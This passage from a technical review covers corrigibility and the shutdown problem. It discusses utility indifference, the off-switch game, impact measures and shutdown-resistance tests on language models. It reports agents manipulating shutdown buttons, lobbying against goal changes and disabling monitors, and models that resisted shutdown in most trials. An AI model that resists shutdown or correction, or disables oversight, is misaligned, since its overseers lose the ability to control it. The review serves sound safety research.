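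Without a bound on the distance between inputs, it is hard to decide which attacks should count. For example, a user who gets a model to repeat a harmful sentence has learned nothing new. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score, so researchers must also measure whether it is still useful.

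Rando and colleagues want to measure scientific progress on narrow formal problems like the norm ball. They mention limits on how much text an attacker may add or change as possible examples. They acknowledge the opposing view that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, and they accept that showing a real weakness is valuable even without a formal definition of harm. They also note that the norm-ball problem is still unsolved after a decade. Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from mislabeled images, so a version for text would need people to check whether the permitted changes preserve meaning.

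Recent definitions mostly leave that choice open. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) measures a model's loss under a set of permitted changes, which need not be small in any particular distance. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) drops distance and calls a model robust if it behaves consistently while the meaning relevant to the task stays the same. This covers accents and background noise as well as deliberate attacks. The definition avoids both sides of the norm-ball flaw, but anyone testing a model against it has to judge when the meaning has stayed the same, and copying labels was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

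*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) returns to an exact formula:

robustness = 1 − the highest risk from any attack in the permitted family

Whoever uses the formula also has to specify the permitted attacks and the undesirable outputs. Suppose three kinds of attack carry risks of 2%, 5% and 40%. The model's robustness is 60% if the permitted attacks include all three, and 95% if they exclude the third.

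## Corrigibility defined by conditions on a shutdown button

The definitions so far are based on a program's answers. An agent that pursues a goal can also interfere with the people who might correct it. A drone that gains utility only from delivering pizza can't deliver any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

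Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* how to make an agent corrigible despite such incentives. They released the work as a report in 2014 and presented it at a workshop in January 2015. They informally describe a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction without resistance or manipulation, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. Their mathematics covers only an agent with a single shutdown button, which they meant as a toy model, not a design for a real switch.

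### Five conditions on a utility function

In the model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, UN, which may contain mistakes, and another, US, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions:

1. If the programmers press the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
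2. The agent has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to make anyone else press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises UN.

The five conditions cover less than the informal description of corrigibility. An agent could meet all five without telling anyone about a cut wire it had noticed behind the button.

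The simplest combination uses UN when nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down when somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this reward can be too low or too high. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to either lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table gives the agent's expected utility for each choice.

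| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | **27.9** |

The agent leaves the button alone only when shutting down is worth about as much to it as working. With a reward of 30 for shutting down, an agent that couldn't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press it. Nobody can set the right reward in advance, because the value of working changes. For example, an agent that was indifferent at first and then won the lottery would have a new reason to avoid shutdown.

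### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong had already suggested letting the agent calculate the reward itself. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would stop the guard first. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that it valued the explosion exactly as much as no explosion, which would not require anyone to understand its other goals.

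Soares and colleagues applied a version of this to the button. If a1 is the agent's first action, the combined function is UN when nobody presses the button and US + f(a1) when somebody does, with the correction term

f(a1) = E[UN | not pressed] − E[US | pressed]

where E stands for the average, given that the agent has taken a1. The first part of f pays the agent for the work it loses by shutting down. The second part takes away whatever it expects to gain from shutting down.

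Now suppose the programmers press the button. The agent's expected utility is then

E[US | pressed] + f(a1) = E[UN | not pressed]

which is exactly what it expects if they don't press it. Let q be the chance of a press after a1. The agent's overall expected utility is

(1 − q) × E[UN | not pressed] + q × E[UN | not pressed] = E[UN | not pressed]

so q drops out. In the example above, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and either kind of interference is worth 9, so the agent doesn't interfere. It also shuts down when it should, because f depends only on its first action and can't affect its choice of the second.

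But the agent now ranks its first actions in exactly the same order as a UN-maximiser that is certain nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with this.

In the first problem, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, the coin is equally likely to land either way when nobody presses the button, so watching is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[UN | not pressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. On tails, it shuts down and receives 10 in compensation.

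The same reasoning can lead the agent to take reckless bets. Suppose it can choose between a certain payoff of 50 and a bet with a 1% chance of paying 1,000 and otherwise nothing. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, the bet is worth 1,000 to it. An agent without access to the button might get people to press it by threatening to do damage after every loss. If people would instead shut the agent down after something it considers good news, it has an incentive to change those people.

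Armstrong wanted something like a quantum measurement to trigger the explosives, partly so that the probability of triggering them would stay constant. The probability of a button press can change, because programmers press the button when they are worried.

The second problem concerns successors. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take 1 unit of work. U_S assigns −1,000 to machinery that keeps running after a shutdown.

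| | Stoppable machinery | Unstoppable machinery |
|---|---|---|
| UN if nobody presses | 10 | 11 |
| US if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term f | 10 − 0 = 10 | 11 + 1,000 = 1,011 |
| Agent's utility if somebody presses | 10 | 11 |

The correction term cancels the agent's entire loss from the disaster, so the agent builds the unstoppable machinery to save 1 unit. It would do the same to save a thousandth of a unit, no matter how bad the disaster was under US. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would take great care.

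Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but that the successor problem would be harder because conditions 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a UN-maximiser until someone presses the button can't also use resources to keep its successors stoppable. They said in the abstract that no corrigible solution yet existed.

### An agent that meets the list and still lobbies

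These flaws were plain to anyone who read the 2015 paper, so this is not a case of people adopting a definition before anyone had tested it. Researchers kept working on indifference, but they adopted the list of conditions as the standard. Soares and colleagues had offered that list as a minimum, with the words "at least".

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman designed an agent that met all five conditions and a sixth of his own. In the paper's second version (2020), he added that an agent could satisfy all of them and still be "less corrigible than we would ideally like".

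Holtman (2020), *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives the counterexample. An agent runs a car factory and values a petrol car twice as much as an electric one. After its sixth step, the people decide they want electric cars and upload a new goal that penalises petrol cars. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby against the change. An ordinary agent lobbies whenever it has any power to delay the decision. Holtman's agent gets a correction, much like f, for the difference between what it would have earned under the old goal and what it can earn under the new one, and it never lobbies.

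Holtman then made the people slightly more realistic. If the factory keeps making petrol cars after the upload, they conclude that something has broken, and after three steps they disable the petrol-car machinery. The real agent never provokes this, because it obeys the upload. But to calculate its correction, it simulates a future in which it ignores the upload and keeps making petrol cars until the people disable the machinery. A later upload postpones this, so the agent gains by delaying the upload. In the simulations, it lobbied when each attempt delayed the decision by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step. It didn't lobby when each attempt caused a shorter delay, because lobbying wasn't worth the effort, or when each attempt caused a delay of one step or more.

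The plain-language version of condition 2 seems to forbid this lobbying. But Holtman's mathematical version requires only that the agent's choices stay the same no matter who or what controls the signal from the upload terminal, and the agent meets that requirement. It lobbies because of what the people would do next. Holtman accepts the limitation because he sees no practical way to define manipulation without loopholes, let alone build a sensor for it.

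The agent also plans as if its goal will never change. In one simulation, just before the upload, it stopped production to build extra machinery for petrol cars, which it never used. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps paying a subsidy until the day the policy ends. He considers it partly a virtue, since officials who ignore a coming change of policy don't spend their time fighting it. However, the agent also skipped maintenance on the machinery for electric cars, which broke down soon after the people asked for electric cars. Adding a penalty to the agent's original goal fixed this, but someone had to anticipate the problem to add it.

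### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, replaced conditions on the agent's incentives with conditions on what it does and what happens to the user. Their definition, shutdown instructability, has three parts:

- **Obedience.** If we intervene to make the user request shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance.** The user requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off if the agent stopped.
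- **Caution.** The expected result of shutting the agent down is no worse than neutral, which counts as 0.

The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose continuing the conversation is worth 4 to half its users and −6 to the other half.

| The chatbot | Value of shutting it down | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Ignores requests to stop | 0 | −1 |
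| Hides the harm, so nobody asks it to stop | 0 | −1 |
| Makes itself indispensable | −10 | −1 |

The last chatbot is obedient and its users are vigilant, but they let it continue because continuing is worth −6 and stopping is worth −10. Caution rules this case out by requiring that stopping be no worse than neutral. Together, the three conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. A vigilant user asks the agent to stop whenever stopping would be better, and an obedient agent does so. The result is at least as good as always stopping, and so no worse than neutral.

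An agent could also decide for itself when it ought to shut down, whatever the user says, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. One of their example agents manipulates the user, does the opposite of the resulting instruction, and still gets the right result. It fails if the user changes their mind and simply wants it to obey. They prove that an agent remains at least as good as shutdown after any such change if and only if the agent is obedient and the user is vigilant, provided the change doesn't make the user less vigilant.

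The definition permits things that the informal description forbids. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating the user into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant user would still let it continue. The definition is also hard to apply, because vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the user, and an engineer who could write that down could tell the agent to maximise it directly.

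Carey and Everitt compared earlier proposals against the definition and found that each met it only under strong assumptions. These proposals included deference through uncertainty, where the agent obeys because it is unsure what the user wants. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, came closer to meeting the definition than utility indifference. Under causal indifference, the agent adds its average UN if an intervention prevented the request to its average US if an intervention caused it. Intervening on the button doesn't affect the coin, so the arm is worth no more than watching. In the machinery example, stoppable machinery scores 10 + 0 and unstoppable machinery scores 11 − 1,000, so the agent gives up 1 point to keep the machinery stoppable. But it has no incentive to tell the user what they need to know to ask for shutdown at the right time.

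### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, revised a 2025 proposal that starts by letting the agent refuse shutdown without penalty. An agent that can do this has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown in another way. Hudson then gives each action the value it would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting shutdown.

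In the standard example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and has to pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A detour leads to a button that disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 10, taking the detour subtracts 1 from that, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original value | Transformed value |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
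| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | **10.1** |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Each of these immediate rewards includes a prediction of long-run value, but the agent has to be myopic and compare only the immediate rewards. Otherwise it would again have a reason to preserve its goal for later. Hudson proves that the transformed agent works as well as the original until a request arrives. The transformation also removes the coin problem, because the agent values the arm as if it could refuse the shutdown that follows. Tails would still leave it with nothing, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

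Ensuring that an agent's successors are also corrigible remains difficult. Hudson's extension penalises actions that create incorrigible agents, but it assumes that someone can list those actions. The basic method also gives the agent no reason to avoid disabling the shutdown channel if it loses nothing by doing so.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction but not its original goal.

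### No preference between lives of different length

Elliott Thornley's proposal drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The proposal rests on a theorem that Thornley published in 2024 and that Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore have no preference between what it expects in each case.

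*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives of the agent) of the same length. Such an agent prefers a long life with two coins to an equally long life with one coin. It has no preference between a long life and a short one, so it won't give anything up to change how long it lasts.

Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between a short life with one coin and every long life, it would also have to be indifferent between a long life with one coin and a long life with two, and would have no reason to pick up the second coin. If it merely lacks a preference between the short life and each long life, it can still prefer two coins to one.

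Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, turned this into two measurements. Neutrality is high when the agent chooses unpredictably between lengths. If P(l) is the chance that it ends up with a life of length l, then

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the same length 90% of the time scores 0.47. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of that length:

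Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the experiments. *Towards shutdownable agents* describes the aim as training agents to be neutral about when they get shut down. The team's agents scored close to the maximum on both measures in small grid worlds.

Thorstad objects that Usefulness doesn't measure how useful an agent is. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short life and nine in a long one, and can choose the long life by pressing a button.

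| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the short life | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses each half the time | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Always chooses the long life | 0 | 1 | 9 |

All three have a perfect Usefulness score. If the long life offered 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50 and the last one 99, so the loss can be as large as we like. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

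As Thorstad acknowledges, Cullen and colleagues had already conceded that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which the average number of coins captures better. Thornley argues that agents who ignore the probabilities of different lengths can still be useful. Part of the loss is also deliberate, since an agent that always chose the life with more coins would resist shutdown whenever resisting earned it more. But an agent can also extend its life without resisting shutdown. A measure based only on length does not distinguish a drone that recharges its battery from one that hides its off switch.

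Hudson instead objects that an agent that ignores the probability of each length will treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, so it may not be fully corrigible.

### Shutdown tests on language models

A language model has no written utility function to check against the five conditions, so researchers define shutdown resistance by what a model does in a test. In a study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each one. Partway through, they received a message that running it again would start a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

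Those models had instructions to finish the problems but none to allow the shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Explaining that shutdown mattered more than the current task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and stating that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

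Part of the remaining resistance may have been confusion, because the way to comply was to run the same command that normally continued the work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, explained this to three leading models, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after learning this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and think that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

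In a larger test from October 2026, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted clear shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and let the models verify the sender's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, non-compliance averaged between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model on a single set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that the signature was genuine and still carried on, often to finish the task.

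The scoring rules also have edge cases. A model counted as non-compliant if it refused, asked to postpone the shutdown or kept working. In tests based on real developers' conversations, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses with a recorded reason were cases where the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but selected "defer" instead of "terminate".

In trials that Biyani and colleagues ran without signatures, non-compliance on the hardest set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. They then hid shutdown requests, which the models should have ignored, in files that the models read during their work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had complied with 96% of the genuine requests on those tasks, stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A test that used only genuine requests would have ranked Gemini far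 above both, although anyone who could edit a file it read could usually shut it down.

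## The off-switch game and deference through uncertainty

Utility indifference gives an agent a fixed goal and then corrects for the shutdown button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives a robot the goal of satisfying a particular person's preferences, but leaves it uncertain what they are. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that it was about to do something wrong, and so has a reason to stop.

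The game builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which the same four researchers had proposed earlier. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot tries to maximise a reward it is given, while in inverse reinforcement learning it infers a reward from someone's behaviour. In CIRL, a person and a robot share one reward that only the person knows, so the robot has to learn about it from what the person does.

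### Why waiting wins

The robot is considering a single action, whose value to the person is U. It has three options:

- **Act** without asking, for instance by disabling the switch first. This yields U.
- **Switch itself off.** This yields 0.
- **Wait.** The robot proposes the action, and the person either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

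E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do without asking. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while waiting yields 6 because the person stops every harmful action. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of U, instead of the person deciding, waiting would yield 1. The robot gains from waiting because the person's choice depends on U.

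People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. If the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, acting yields 8 and waiting yields 9 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.1. In both cases the limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot waits only for someone less likely to err than it is.

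A robot that is certain an action is good will wait for a person's decision only if that person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in the original paper, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result for a person whose judgement is noisy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also thought it was sometimes right for a robot to override people. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

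More uncertainty gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait, but exaggerating that uncertainty can make it less useful. This happened in simulations where the robot also got a noisy reading of what the person wanted, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warned that, in their model, the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source, it could disable the switch, learn U, and then decide. In the first example, a perfect source would yield 6, which is more than the robot would get by waiting for a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

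### How the result spread

Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, presented the game to a wider audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Neth (2025) recounts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Russell saw the theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". In Russell's example, an assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking yields 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking yields 18.

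Others have since relied on the result, with varying care about its conditions. Thorstad calls CIRL "one standard solution to the shutdown problem" and mentions Neth's objections only in a footnote. Clark (2026) is more careful and notes in the abstract of *The Veto Variable* that deference depends on a well-calibrated agent and a rational human. The original theorem explicitly assumed a rational human, so readers could see at least that limit.

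### A sign error in the reward

The theorem assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about what the person might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, removed this assumption. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the person knows θ. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 instead of either 2 or −50.

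A faulty robot takes the risky action even if the person tells it to shut down, because it values shutdown at 0 and nothing it could learn about θ would make it expect less than 2 from the action. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the person's average payoff across all cases. No other case gives the person more than 2, so their average payoff is negative whatever they do.

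The person can do better if engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the command. The person then orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys, which yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation where the command works if it can.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors in the robot's model to future work. Carey's example shows why this omission especially matters for an off switch. People need the switch most when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify.

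### Nervous people and reckless people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error mainly with a formula in which people err most when little is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues allowed any pattern of errors. They showed that the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the person chooses correctly in each case.

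The direction of the errors therefore matters. The confident robot from before thinks U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so acting has an expected value of 8.

| Person | Refuses good actions | Allows bad actions | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs equally both ways | 5% | 5% | 8.5 |
| Reckless | 0% | 90% | 8.1 |
| Nervous | 20% | 0% | 7.2 |

The robot defers to the reckless person, who hardly ever stops it, and overrides the nervous one, who would stop every harmful action. This is the right choice if the robot's beliefs are accurate, but if they are too optimistic, the nervous person's veto would have helped.

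### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues, 2024), each side knows something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that would delete a person's files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system they have, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

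| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The overall average is 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when it has modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though both sides are rational and want the same thing.

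The assistant could solve this problem by telling the person which code it has. The person could then choose correctly every time, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait if it can tell the person everything it knows. Sharing only some of the missing information, however, can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waited when the person knew only the first digit of the version number, but ran some code without asking when the person knew the whole number. Allowing the assistant a few more messages, but not enough to share everything it knows, can have the same effect.

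Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noted that a robot might lack a fact the person has, and listed uncertainty about the robot's plans among the complications to study later. Their model also assumed that the robot loses nothing by asking. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results need this assumption. In the earlier examples, waiting for a perfect person gains 4 points over acting when the robot is 60% confident but only 1 point when it is 90% confident, so the more confident robot would act without asking if asking lost it more than 1 point.

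### Answers that mislead

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened waiting to receiving free information, which, by a known theorem, never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that they had not discussed the theorem's conditions. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Certainty about updating is unrealistic, since exact updating is too hard to compute in general and any physical system can malfunction.

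Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that meets these conditions. Suppose the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking yields 40, and asking yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, because of a bad phone line or a polite lie, asking yields

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

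so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. At 2%, Rob would have no objection to hearing Alice's answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said. Valuing information is therefore different from deferring, because deferring means acting on the answer.

The arithmetic is the same as for human error, which the 2016 paper covered. Neth adds an argument about the purpose of the game. The robot's uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. But if answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and those may be just as hard to get right.

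One reply is that a robot should ignore an answer that is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this when the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable, but the same reasoning can be disastrous when those beliefs are strange. In an example from Russell's book, a plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. If the robot were sure enough that people wouldn't mind, it could go ahead without asking.

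### Paying the agent to wait

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) rewards the agent directly for waiting instead of relying on uncertainty. The agent adds up five weighted utilities, with the weights chosen so that safety always outweighs the task. The weights below are one set that meets Nayebi's conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the low-impact score is either 0 or −1.

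| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 43 |
| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a list of features of the world | 21 |
| Task | The ordinary value of the outcome | 1 |

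Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 43 = 86 points and loses at most 85 (44 for truthfulness, 21 for impact and 20 on the task), so the agent always waits. Nayebi proves that in a one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game, every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, has no measured impact, and only then pursues its task. It therefore meets four of the five corrigibility conditions. The fifth, about successors, doesn't arise in a single step.

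The result holds however irrational the person is and whatever each side knows, so it handles the counterexamples from Wängberg and colleagues and from Garber and colleagues. But it also means that the agent would wait for the toddler and would carry out harmful actions for someone who approves everything. To guarantee that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the person is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, as Carey and Everitt did.

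Nayebi's definition of access to the switch is also flawed. It counts the switch as working if pressing it leads to a shutdown state, but the shutdown states include every state that can follow a press, so even a switch with a cut wire counts as working. The theorem still holds because the reward for waiting is enough to prove it, but the utility for switch access adds no protection. A separate definition of "shut down" would fix that, although the agent would then lose as many points for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one.

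Nayebi extends the theorem to many steps by requiring any new agents to inherit the same five utilities. The proof also requires the agent to discount the future heavily. Its discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later, must be below 1/2, or below 1/3 with a low-impact score like the one above. For agents with higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to a smaller range. The proof still fails, because the gain from one safe step is at most twice the largest reward, and at a discount factor of 1/2 or more, the proof's allowance for later losses is at least as large. The conclusion might still be true, but it would need a different proof.

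The low-impact utility adapts attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Nayebi's version compares the agent's beliefs about the listed features before and after its move. Its baseline is a world where nothing changes, so the agent is penalised for a power cut even if a storm caused it. Because the comparison uses beliefs, the agent can also be penalised for learning something. If it is 50% sure the power is on, and learns from the person's reply that it is, it gets a penalty of 0.5 on that feature even though nothing in the world has changed. Nayebi doesn't address either problem.

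The proof also assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message that reduces the penalty to zero. But if the approved action itself changes the listed features, the agent can lose 21 points for impact and gain at most 20 on the task. It then does better when the person refuses, as long as a refusal doesn't change those features. The agent would therefore choose whichever true statements were most likely to make the person refuse, although a corrigible agent is supposed to have no incentive to get itself shut down.

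## Measures of an agent's impact on its surroundings

Nayebi's low-impact score adapts a measure from 2018, when researchers were trying to stop agents from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. A robot whose only goal is to cross a room quickly will walk through a vase that stands in its way. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else it should leave alone. They would rather have one general formula for how much the robot changes its surroundings, called an impact measure, and subtract it from the reward:

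total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the actual state of the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the penalty should make the robot walk around the vase, because breaking it would save only a moment. A robot that has to make an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

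### States and goals within reach

An older approach was to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y, and let γ be a discount factor of at most 1. Then

R(x; y) = the highest average of γ^N that the agent can achieve

With γ = 1, R(x; y) is the best chance of ever reaching y from x. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(actual; baseline). It equals its maximum, 1, after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase carries the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

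In June 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how much of the world the agent has put out of its own reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. A room with two vases has four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 0.75.

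Alex Turner replaced states with goals in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which introduced attainable utility preservation on an online forum for alignment research in September. Naiff and Goel (2023) give the formula from a 2020 paper by Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in *Low-impact agency*:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest score the agent can expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose a drone that does nothing could score 4, 6 and 10 on three other goals. If it damages a rotor, it could score only 2, 3 and 5. The scores change by a total of 10, which is divided by the original total of 20 to give a penalty of 0.5. If it instead picks up a second battery and could then score 6, 9 and 15, the penalty is also 0.5. Relative reachability penalises only losses, but Turner also penalised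 gains to discourage agents from seeking power, which helps with almost any goal.

The measures count damage very differently. The table compares them, without discounting, for a room where 100 vases are the only things that can change. The last column uses 100 goals, each of which is to have one particular vase intact.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
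|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |

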